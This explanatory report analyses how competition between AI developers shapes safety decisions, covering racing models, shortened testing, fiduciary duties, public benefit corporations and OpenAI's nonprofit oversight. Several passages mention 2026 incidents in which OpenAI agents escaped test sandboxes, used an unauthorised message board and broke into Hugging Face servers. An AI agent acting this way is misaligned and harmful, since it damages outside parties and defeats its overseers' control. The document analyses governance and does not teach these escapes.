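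θ can even be negative if only safe products sell. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they performed well but crashed often.

The paper also considers giving one company cheaper computing power than its rivals. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured company can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can backfire, even when it goes to the more cautious company, because a rival may neglect safety to keep up.

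In the model, no company can enter or leave the race, and winning is worth the same however good the winner's AI is. The equations were too complex to solve exactly, so the claims were checked by computer at a limited number of points.

Companies can also respond to a new safeguard by speeding up. In Gan's model, requiring every company to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. But the companies also shift computing power from customers to capability research, raising its share from 50% to 75%, which offsets part of the benefit.

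### What rivals can see

In November 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the rivalry between the main developers a "race dynamic in the fog of war", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). He said this was "a bad thing" and that the time called for more caution. Altman has an interest in describing the rivalry this way, since it presents OpenAI's speed as a response to other companies. But rivals do know little about each other's containment. A release shows everyone what a model can do, but outsiders can't see how a company isolates a training run or monitors an internal test.

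Visibility matters because companies that can see each other's choices can respond to them. Suppose the two companies in the example play the game repeatedly, and each stays careful until the other rushes, after which both rush in every later round. A company that rushes first gets 60 once and then 10 in every later round, instead of 50 each time. Staying careful is better as long as the company values each round at least 20% as much as the one before it. If secrecy lets a company rush for two rounds before its rival reacts, it gets 60 twice, and the 20% rises to about 45%, which makes it harder to keep both companies careful.

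*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller model. In the model, two profit-seeking firms continuously adjust their speed, and can pause and later resume, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of that research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. If a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it releases them, it can build a larger lead before the other firm responds, so restraint is harder to sustain.

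This result differs from that of *Racing to the Precipice*, where ignorance is safest, because the two models let teams do different things with the information. In the older model, a team that learns its rival is close can only take more risk, because it chooses once. In the newer one, each firm knows that if it speeds up, the other will notice and can react. Openness helps companies that expect to keep dealing with each other, but it could do harm near the end of a race, when there is no later round in which to respond.

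The effect of competition also depends on what companies know about each other. A company feels pressure to hurry when it knows a rival is close behind, but has one less reason to skimp on containment if it knows that rival is isolating its training runs properly. Companies currently know more about how close their rivals are than about how well those rivals isolate their training runs.

Even well-informed firms may keep racing if they don't trust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier 2026 paper, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can each stop for good and keep the profits from what they have already built. Further development is the only source of danger, and each firm sees at once when the other stops. If the firms doubt each other's rationality strongly enough, they race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race to the end. When trust is high,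 two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. The result is encouraging for companies whose leaders know each other well, but it assumes a firm can stop the danger by stopping its own work.

### Losses that rivals share

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a very large danger may not make competing companies cautious. If a rival is going to deploy a dangerous system anyway, a company faces the same catastrophe whether or not it deploys too, so only the advantage of being first affects its choice. Tan finds that competitors may then deploy systems that they expect to lose money on once they account for the risk, and that a larger catastrophe widens the range of situations in which they do so.

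In the two-company example, whether a shared loss discourages racing depends on what causes the accident. Suppose an accident becomes possible as soon as either company is fast, and the expected loss to each is 30 whether one or both are fast. Against a fast rival, being careful now gives −30 and being fast gives −20. The 30 cancels out, as Tan argues, and being fast is still better by 10. But against a careful rival, being fast gives 30 and being careful gives 50. Both companies would now stay careful if each expected the other to, so the shared loss does help if it is clear before anyone starts to race.

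Now suppose that each fast company adds its own separate risk, again lowering both companies' payoffs by 30. Against a fast rival, a company gets −50 if it is fast and −30 if it is careful. Being careful is better whatever the rival does, because a company that holds back reduces the danger.

This second version is closer to the containment failures of 2026. OpenAI's agents would have broken into Hugging Face no matter how careful Google or Anthropic had been, and a breach at another developer would have added to the harm. A company can therefore prevent its own accidents without waiting for anyone else. Tan's argument fits better where, as Tan assumes, one company's success would give it overwhelming power and any company's failure would be a global disaster. Tan also assumes that the second company to succeed gets almost nothing.

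*Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches a more hopeful conclusion about shared losses because the leading firm can reduce the risk by pausing. The firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high they keep pace with safety research out of self-interest, without government involvement. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

Fudenberg and Koh's equations give a simple test of when two evenly matched firms would both gain by slowing down. If racing would increase each firm's profits by 20% a year and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, slowing to match it would reduce that growth to 10% a year. Both firms would gain from slowing if racing carried an effective risk of disaster above 10% a year. A 10% annual risk of permanently ending both firms' profits is very high, so at more ordinary levels of risk they would prefer to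 race. The model includes only the firms' own losses, and losses to the public would justify slowing down at a much lower risk.

### Evidence of shortened testing

The clearest public evidence that rivalry has cut into safety work comes from two press reports about OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI presented the model a day before Google's annual developer conference. Employees told the Post that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

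In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside testers had to examine new models from months to days. The newspaper linked the change to competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

Both reports relied heavily on unnamed sources and concern one company, OpenAI. They show that it had less time for tests and that some of those involved thought it was too little, but they don't establish how many problems the shorter tests missed. Automated tests can check more in a day than people could in a week, but they will not find a danger that nobody has thought to test for.

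The effects of rivalry are also hard to separate from those of ordinary commercial pressure. A company without competitors would still want revenue sooner, and its managers would still set launch dates. The best evidence would compare how long one company tested similar models when a rival was about to release something and when no rival was. The timing of the GPT-4o launch suggests that rivalry played a part, but it is a single case.

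Tan, citing The Economist, notes that several well-known safety researchers resigned from OpenAI in 2024 over concerns that commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety. They knew the company well, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of its staff. Some developers have also put competitor clauses in their safety frameworks, the published policies that tie a model's capabilities to required safeguards. These clauses loosen a promise when rivals don't keep a similar one, so the companies that wrote them evidently expected competition to put pressure on safety.

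These accounts are about pre-release tests for dangerous behaviour. They are less directly relevant to containment, because the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. Longer testing would not have prevented it, and more testing in a poorly monitored sandbox might have given agents more opportunities to escape.

### Rewards for safety

Competition can also make companies more careful if buyers care about accidents and can tell which products are likely to cause them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells AI access to competing businesses. In one example, travel agencies use a chatbot to answer customers, and an agency's reputation suffers if the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

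The agencies in this model generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits, because each wants an edge over the others. The developer also has a reason to invest, even if nobody blames it for accidents. A safer AI model is worth more to the agencies, so the developer can charge them more for access. But it may still invest too little, because the agencies keep part of the benefit.

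Tsoy looks only at everyday failures, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. In Tsoy's model, extra safety training never makes the AI less useful. The result supports the view that business customers will pay for reliability, which is how Anthropic earns much of its revenue. It provides little evidence about whether those customers will pay a developer to stop agents from attacking somebody else's servers.

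Drug companies are under intense pressure to be first but rarely race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) both explain that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for their makers. Doctors and patients also prefer medicines with a proven record. Buyers of AI, who can see little of its safety, may put features and performance first, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*. The comparison suggests that strong safeguards are compatible with strong competition, but that customer pressure alone did not produce them in the drug industry.

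Anthropic claims that a successful and careful company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to avoid looking worse. In a September 2026 essay quoted by NPR, Amodei wrote that the company wanted to show it was possible "to build carefully and succeed commercially". There is some evidence of copying. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. But government pressure could also explain that, and publishing a policy is much easier than following it.

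Copying also reduces the commercial reward for developing safeguards. Safety research has high upfront costs and its benefits spill over to competitors, which Trout gives as a reason to expect companies to do too little of it. If a rival can adopt a new safeguard within months, the company that paid to develop it gains only a brief advantage. The public benefits from the copying, but a company that cares only about profit may wait for another company to develop the safeguard.

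Some delays seem to have done little commercial harm. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic postponed training its next flagship model, so both evidently thought they could withstand a delay. Their decisions are evidence against the idea that every week is decisive. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was missing revenue targets late in the year, but the delay is only one possible reason. If Anthropic loses customers, it will lose them later, when the postponed model would have been on sale.

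There is little good data on whether buyers reward containment. Anthropic's revenue is consistent with customers valuing its reputation for safety, but they may just like its models. A more informative test would compare contract renewals at OpenAI before and after the attack on Hugging Face, particularly among customers with sensitive data. If few of them left or asked for better terms, the commercial penalty for a serious containment failure would be small.

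The evidence about staff is similarly limited. The 2024 resignations suggest that a company can lose skilled people by seeming careless. But this would affect its decisions only if enough people left, or refused to join, to slow its research more than the safeguards would.

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing after warning investors that its commitment to safety could reduce their returns. They were evidently willing to accept that commitment, but the sale does not show that they paid extra for it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the share price would react to safety decisions that hurt profits, giving investors a reason to pressure the company against making them. Anthropic's training delay, announced soon after the listing, gave investors an early chance to react, although other news also affects a single day's share price.

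## What directors owe, and to whom

Investors who dislike a costly safety delay can sell their shares or vote for other directors, but they can rarely persuade a court to overturn the delay. Courts are just as reluctant to overturn a board's decision not to delay. Delaware law matters most here because Anthropic and OpenAI both incorporated there.

### What an ordinary board may do for safety

Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to look after someone else's interests instead of their own. They must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and act in good faith and without favouring themselves (the duty of loyalty). Weiss explains in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that, on the usual reading of Delaware law, the directors of an ordinary company owe this duty to its shareholders and may help customers or the public only as a way of making shareholders richer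 in the long run.

This still leaves directors a lot of room. Unsafe AI can lead to lawsuits, bad publicity and stricter regulation, so they can reasonably think that safeguards are good for business. Courts also follow the business judgment rule, which means they don't second-guess a decision that directors made with adequate information and no personal stake. A shareholder who challenges such a decision has to show that the directors acted in bad faith or that the decision was too irrational to count as a business decision. Weiss notes that some scholars think no one can enforce the duty to maximise shareholders' wealth unless directors openly admit to ignoring it.

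Directors have less discretion when they sell the company for cash, because the shareholders then have no stake in its long-term future. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they distrusted him.

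Directors also may not knowingly break the law for profit, so if a government requires a safeguard, the board can no longer choose whether to build it.

### What a public benefit corporation adds

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors of these companies to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of affected people and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity.

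Three questions about such a company are easy to confuse: whether its directors are allowed to favour safety, whether they are required to, and whether anyone can force them to.

They may. The board can accept a loss to shareholders for the public's sake without claiming that the shareholders will gain in the end.

The law doesn't set how much weight directors must give each interest. They meet the balancing duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that nobody of sound judgment would approve it. A board that considers the public's safety and then puts revenue first can pass this test.

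Directors owe no duty to the public under these rules, so the owner of a server that an AI agent breaks into cannot sue them for striking the wrong balance. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

Listing therefore greatly reduces the stake a plaintiff needs. At the $2 trillion value that Anthropic reached on its stock-market debut, 2% of the shares would cost $40 billion, 20,000 times the $2 million that a plaintiff now needs. OpenAI was unlisted when it restructured in October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, puts the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion at that time. The whole company was therefore worth about $500 billion, and a plaintiff would have needed about $10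 billion in shares.

A safety campaigner could afford $2 million of Anthropic stock, but to sue over a board decision, they would generally have had to own shares when the board made it. Most other shareholders have little reason to sue over a release that makes them money. Even a successful plaintiff might get only a court order, not damages. Unless directors have a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise, failing to balance competing interests doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty, so the charter can exempt them from damages. Weiss reports that critics of OpenAI's restructuring knew of no Delaware suit that had tried to enforce a public benefit corporation's mission.

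The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years. The report must give the board's objectives for the public benefit and for the people the company affects, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company met the objectives. But the board picks the standards, so a developer could choose measures that reveal almost nothing about how often its models escape their sandboxes. The company also doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require this. Gadinis expects the stock-market listing to lead to more disclosure, because investors will ask questions and the company will want their trust.

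### The duty to know about central risks

Directors of both kinds of company have to make some effort to find out what is going wrong. This duty of oversight is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case. Directors breach it if they don't try to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, or if they set one up and deliberately ignore it. Carelessness is not enough, because a breach requires that directors knew they were failing in their duty. Delaware judges call a *Caremark* claim one of the hardest in company law to win.

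Suing directors for failed oversight became somewhat less hopeless after the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Three people died after listeria contaminated the company's products, as Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* recounts. According to the shareholder who sued, Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, no regular discussion of it and no rule that managers report on it. The court let the suit go ahead, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only food, and that following the regulations did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety. Blue Bell was privately held, so the duty doesn't depend on a stock-market listing. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical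 Subjects* (2019) says the ruling underlined the existing duty and did not greatly expand it.

Two years later, a Delaware court applied the same reasoning to aircraft in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). Two of Boeing's 737 MAX planes had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Boeing's shareholders alleged that:

- No board committee had direct responsibility for aircraft safety.
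- Attendance at the board's first call after the first crash was optional.
- The audit committee gave the crash parts of five-minute slots, on factory disruption, supplies and legal issues.
- Managers had received safety complaints from employees, and an internal analysis had found that a pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond to a software fault faced catastrophe. Neither reached the board before the first crash.

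The court let most of the claim against the directors proceed, assuming for that ruling that the allegations were true. The two sides settled before trial for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The shareholders had sued on Boeing's behalf, so the settlement compensated Boeing, not the victims' families.

### Could the oversight duty reach containment?

The Boeing case resembles OpenAI's failures in 2026 because, in both, what staff knew did not reach the people in charge. OpenAI staff saw agents using an unauthorised message board in May and June, but the leaders who handled the server crash in July did not know about it. Shareholders could point to a similar gap in reporting if a developer's directors received no regular reports on containment. Containment is also arguably central to the business of a company whose main product is AI that acts on its own.

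However, food and aircraft safety were heavily regulated, while most AI risk management is still voluntary. The Boeing court also stressed the safety of products that many consumers use, but the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was a prototype in testing. Laws against computer intrusion might partly fill the gap, but they usually require intent, and it is unclear how they apply to an attack that nobody ordered. The argument appears to be untested in court.

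A board with a working safety committee would be hard to sue for having no safety oversight system. Shareholders would have to show that directors knowingly ignored what the committee told them, or that the system existed only on paper. The OpenAI Foundation's board has such a committee, the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across all of OpenAI.

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, want the law to require AI start-ups to have a board safety committee. Boeing created one in August 2019, after both crashes. Such a committee can help with containment only if it hears about internal tests as well as finished products. It would also help if employees could raise concerns directly with the board, which they had no way to do at Boeing.

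The oversight duty mainly requires directors to find out about dangers. Once they know about one, they can still accept it, as long as they act lawfully and in good faith.

### A three-month delay

Suppose a board can delay a new model by three months to finish its safeguards. At the $420 million a month assumed earlier, the company would lose $1.26 billion in revenue. Staff estimate that the delay would reduce the chance of a serious accident from 4% to 1%, and that such an accident would cost society $100 billion. The delay would reduce expected harm by $3 billion.

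Shareholders gain from the delay only if an accident would cost the company more than $42 billion ($1.26 billion divided by 0.03). In 2020, Boeing estimated that the 737 MAX crisis had cost it $20 billion, plus at least $2.5 billion related to litigation, so $42 billion is nearly twice that total. But it is only 2.1% of the value of a $2 trillion company. Directors could honestly believe that a serious accident would cost the company either more or less than this.

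| | Ordinary Delaware company | Delaware public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|
| May the board delay? | Yes, if it believes shareholders will benefit in the long run | Yes, even if it expects shareholders to lose |
| Must it delay? | No, unless a law requires it | No, unless a law requires it, but it must weigh the harm to others |
| Must it try to learn about the danger? | Yes, if the danger is central to the business | Yes, if the danger is central to the business |
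| Who can challenge a release? | Shareholders, mainly by showing bad faith, a conflict of interest or irrationality | The same, but a suit over the balance needs enough shares |
| What can nobody enforce? | Protection of outsiders beyond what the law or shareholders' interests require | Any particular weight for outsiders' safety |

If the directors of a public benefit corporation read the estimates, discuss the $3 billion and release the model on time because a rival is close behind, a shareholder would probably have no case. A shareholder would have a stronger case if the directors never asked who else might get hurt, because they would not have made an informed decision.

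The legal form matters most when directors want to delay and expect shareholders to lose money as a result. In an ordinary company, they would have to find a business reason for the delay, but in a public benefit corporation they could record their real reason. OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty to consider only the company's mission when they make safety decisions.

### Companies without a special safety body

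Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have all published safety frameworks, though none of them is a public benefit corporation. Ortutay notes that Google and Microsoft also regularly report on their efforts to develop AI responsibly. An ordinary corporation can therefore make safety promises, but its management can usually change them.

Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014, but it never made the members public. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, because they thought a single company should not control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that year. DeepMind's founders could not guarantee that their own caution would prevail, because a parent company that owns all the shares can replace a subsidiary's directors. This doesn't show that Google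 is careless about safety.

Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so outside investors cannot force him to speed up or slow down. In practice, he largely controls how the board uses its wide legal discretion.

xAI had a special form and gave it up. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company became a benefit corporation under Nevada law in April 2023, promising a positive effect on society and the environment, and ended that status in May 2024. Yet it went on describing itself as a benefit corporation in its lawsuit against OpenAI, most recently in May 2025, before the change became public. For at least a year, then, outsiders could not rely on what the company said about its own legal duties. A Delaware company can drop the status too, ordinarily with the approval of its board and a majority of the voting shares, unless its charter sets a higher bar.

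### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call companies' tendency to give up their social aims under market pressure "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder offers to buy a listed company at a high price and plans to raise profits by dropping costly safeguards. A shareholder with a tiny stake may dislike the plan but sell anyway, because one person's refusal won't stop the deal. The directors expect this, so they drop the safeguards themselves to keep the share price up and bidders away.

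This mechanism is weak at Anthropic and Meta, where founders hold a majority of the ordinary shareholder votes. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that AI companies also face pressure from staff and suppliers who own part of the business. These "superstakeholders" want the shares to rise in value, and, unlike most shareholders, they can cripple the company by leaving.

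The chapter's main example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, Fan and Nguyen report, and Altman was back within days. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had promised jobs to everyone who left. Many employees also had valuable shares. An employee share sale that closed in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The chapter acknowledges that its account of the employees' motives is speculative. The employees may have sincerely believed their stated reason, that the board was incompetent.

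One remedy in the chapter is a low-interest loan that converts into shares if the company abandons its mission. Existing owners would then hold a smaller stake, which gives them a reason to defend the mission. The difficulty is raising enough money for AI development from lenders who will accept a low return.

Weiss doubts that special structures are worth their cost. Ordinary boards already have wide discretion to favour safety, and investors may demand a lower share price if outsiders with no financial stake can overrule them. Those outsiders may also know less about the technology than the founders. The cost seems to have been manageable for Anthropic, given its record listing, but Weiss expects famous founders to get terms a typical start-up could not.

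Weiss's argument is a good answer to the fear that shareholders will sue a cautious board, but a weaker answer to amoral drift, because a board that is free to favour safety is also free to stop doing so. Weiss shares part of the worry about drift, since even well-meaning directors may give in if the company would otherwise fail. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but it could not keep the company running without the staff who wanted him back.

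## Nonprofit control at OpenAI

A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors can turn down a profit without taking anything from an owner. OpenAI has relied on this idea throughout its history. A nonprofit oversees the commercial company and can, in principle, make it accept a loss for safety. In the earlier worked example, a nonprofit board that counted everyone's losses would insist on full safeguards where the company chose basic ones.

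To do that in practice, the board needs several things:

- It needs a control right (a legal power over the company) that covers the decision in question. A power to block releases doesn't stop a dangerous test.
- It has to hear about the danger in time to act.
- It needs staff who can check what the company's managers tell it.
- The company has to survive the decision. If employees and investors leave when the board says no, the board must either give in or run what is left.

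### From charity to capped profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a tax-exempt nonprofit funded by donations. Its directors had a legal duty to serve its purpose, which was to fund AI research and share the results for the public's benefit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that usually only a nonprofit's own directors or the state attorney general can sue to enforce such a duty.

OpenAI needed more money for its research, so in 2019 it set up a commercial arm that could sell stakes to investors. Employees moved into it and also received stakes. Investors agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times what they put in, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. OpenAI also promised that investors would not profit from licences for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

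The cap on returns did little to make investors patient. It removed the reason to hurry only for those who expected to reach it, so an investor who hoped to make 20 times their money wanted speed as much as one with no cap. The nonprofit still controlled the company, but investors now stood to gain or lose a lot from its decisions.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, warned of a race without time for safety. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) notes that the Charter also states that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".

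The race would be safer if rivals made similar promises and believed each other. In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, a promise to help a rival finish amounts to low enmity, meaning that a team loses little when its rival wins.

But OpenAI would have to judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to success. The Charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years. OpenAI has predicted that AI may be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, according to Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), so a rival could plausibly meet that condition soon. OpenAI might still not help it, because a company that thinks it is the safest developer will rarely judge a rival careful enough.

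Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, found that the promise was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in September 2026. The coalition also found that OpenAI had given little public indication of how it now regards the promise.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. Their replacements came mainly from the top of government and the technology industry, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*.

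Employees and Microsoft overruled the board's dismissal of Altman, although they had no vote on it. This probably still affects OpenAI, since any director who considers dismissing him again knows what happened to the last directors who tried.

The board's dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive is much weaker evidence about what would happen if the board delayed a dangerous model. The reasons for the dismissal are disputed. One of the directors involved later said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission, while employees accused the board of incompetence. The board's stated complaint was about the chief executive's candour, not about a particular model or safeguard. Employees who would resign over the loss of their chief executive might well accept a later release date, especially if the board gave good reasons.

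Dismissing the chief executive is also a drastic way to influence a safety decision. A power to hold back a single model gives employees and investors less reason to fight the board. When OpenAI restructured two years later, its agreements with two states included such a power.

### The 2025 restructuring

In September 2024, news broke that Altman planned to take control of the company away from the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI argued that it had to change its structure to raise enough money. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, scrutinized the plan. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year-and-a-half investigation, during which OpenAI revised its plan. Under the final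 deal, the nonprofit stayed in charge.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the company's value reaches a certain level, but OpenAI did not say how many. The restructuring also removed the profit caps.

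The Foundation holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. Its control therefore doesn't depend on its 26% stake.

In return for letting the deal proceed, the two attorneys general obtained 20 concessions, by Not For Private Gain's count. Several of them bear directly on containment:

- On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only its mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
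- The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees how the company handles safety in developing models as well as in releasing them.
- The committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if the model meets the limits in OpenAI's own safety framework.
- The committee's chair sits only on the Foundation's board but can observe the company's board meetings.
- The company must give the Foundation the staff and other resources that it reasonably needs, free of charge.
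- Within a year, at least one more director must sit only on the Foundation's board.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, calls this form of nonprofit control "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today" in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). He was describing his own organisation, but he also credits talks with the attorneys general with improving the plan. Not For Private Gain considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, but regards the duty to consider only the mission as the most important concession in the deal.

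### What the mission-only duty changes

In the earlier example, a three-month delay costs $1.26 billion in revenue and reduces expected harm by $3 billion. Other public benefit corporations may weigh their shareholders' loss from the missed revenue against the reduction in harm, but OpenAI's directors would have to ignore that loss. They could still count what the public loses by waiting for the model, so they could release it on time if they thought three months of earlier access was worth more than $3 billion to the public.

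Directors could also justify seeking revenue by appealing to OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. They could reason that the mission requires a company rich enough to stay ahead of less careful rivals. In December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that revenue helps pay to make AI cheaper and more widely available, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. Taylor wrote that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation's stake will be worth and the more charitable work it will fund.

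These arguments may be sincere and sometimes right. But they could justify almost any commercial decision as serving the mission, so the duty protects the public only if directors apply it strictly.

The Foundation's own wealth makes that harder, because its grants depend on the value of its OpenAI shares. Not For Private Gain puts the stake at close to $200 billion. If a delay lowered the share value by 1%, the Foundation would lose nearly $2 billion, about twice the minimum it said in March 2026 that it would spend over the next year.

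OpenAI has also not said publicly which decisions count as safety and security matters. The committee has a contractual right to approve some of the company's actions in this area, but OpenAI has not published the contract. This matters for the July attack, which happened during an internal test. The committee oversees development, so it could at least have asked whether OpenAI was monitoring its tests. Only the contract would show whether it could have ordered OpenAI to stop a test.

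### How the committee has used its power

The best evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed against OpenAI and Altman in 2024. Musk, an early funder of the nonprofit who now owns a rival developer, alleged that they had betrayed the nonprofit's mission by working with Microsoft to make money from its technology.

Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon University professor who chairs the committee, testified at the trial that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also asked for more information before its final review many other times, which delayed the model too. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, says Kolter reported no pushback from the company.

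So the committee can slow a release just by asking questions, and managers who expect those questions may prepare a model more carefully. But the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. What Kolter said would fit a two-day delay to finish some missing tests or a two-month delay to fix a dangerous flaw.

The lack of pushback could mean the company respects the committee's judgment, or the committee has asked only for delays the company could easily accept. Kolter was also describing his own committee's work, in a case where OpenAI was a defendant. It would help to know whether managers had wanted to release either model sooner and how much money the delay cost.

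Even less is public about the committee's role before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident, but it is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier sandbox escapes. In September, TechCrunch reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the year's incidents. OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's approach to safety.

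Kolter may have had good reasons to stay silent while an investigation was under way. But the silence leaves it unclear whether the committee knew about the escapes. If nobody told the committee, OpenAI needs better reporting. If the committee knew and let the tests continue, the problem lies in its judgment or its powers.

### A committee without known staff

The committee's members are part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation still had no chief executive, and it had made its first full-time hires only in March, nearly five months after the restructuring. OpenAI may be lending the committee staff without announcing it, since the agreement on the resources it provides is private.

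Taylor testified at the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, and it can oversee the company without doing research itself. Still, he didn't mention that oversight, which is the nonprofit's most important job for containment. On its website, the OpenAI Foundation likewise presents three grant programmes as the way it is advancing its mission.

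Without its own staff, the committee depends on the people it oversees to tell it what might be wrong. Those people may not know, just as the leaders who handled the server crash in July did not know about the message board. A committee staff member who could read security alerts directly might have connected the crash to the message board.

OpenAI could afford a hundred such people. At $500,000 each, they would cost $50 million a year, or 0.1% of its annualised revenue. A much smaller team could read the incident reports and talk to the staff on call, but it would need the company's permission to do this and the authority to bring a problem straight to the committee.

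### Two boards with mostly the same people

At the time of the restructuring, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both boards in July 2026. Not For Private Gain points out that both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

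Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September, several weeks before the deadline, as the second director to sit only on that board. He had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped develop a method for training models on human feedback, and later founded a research centre on AI safety. He also joined the committee and can observe the company's board meetings but not vote in them, according to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026).

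Christiano is an unusually outspoken choice. When he joined, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the company, suggests the appointment was a public relations move during an uproar over safety. Even if it was, OpenAI took a risk by appointing him, because people would notice if he resigned in protest.

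With Christiano's appointment, two of the Foundation's 11 directors sit only on its board. The other nine also sit on the company's board, so as directors of a charity they have to judge decisions they may have approved as directors of the company. One advantage of the overlap is that they know the company's business at first hand. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research on companies owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe. That research suggests that some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's management helps keep management from putting profit first.

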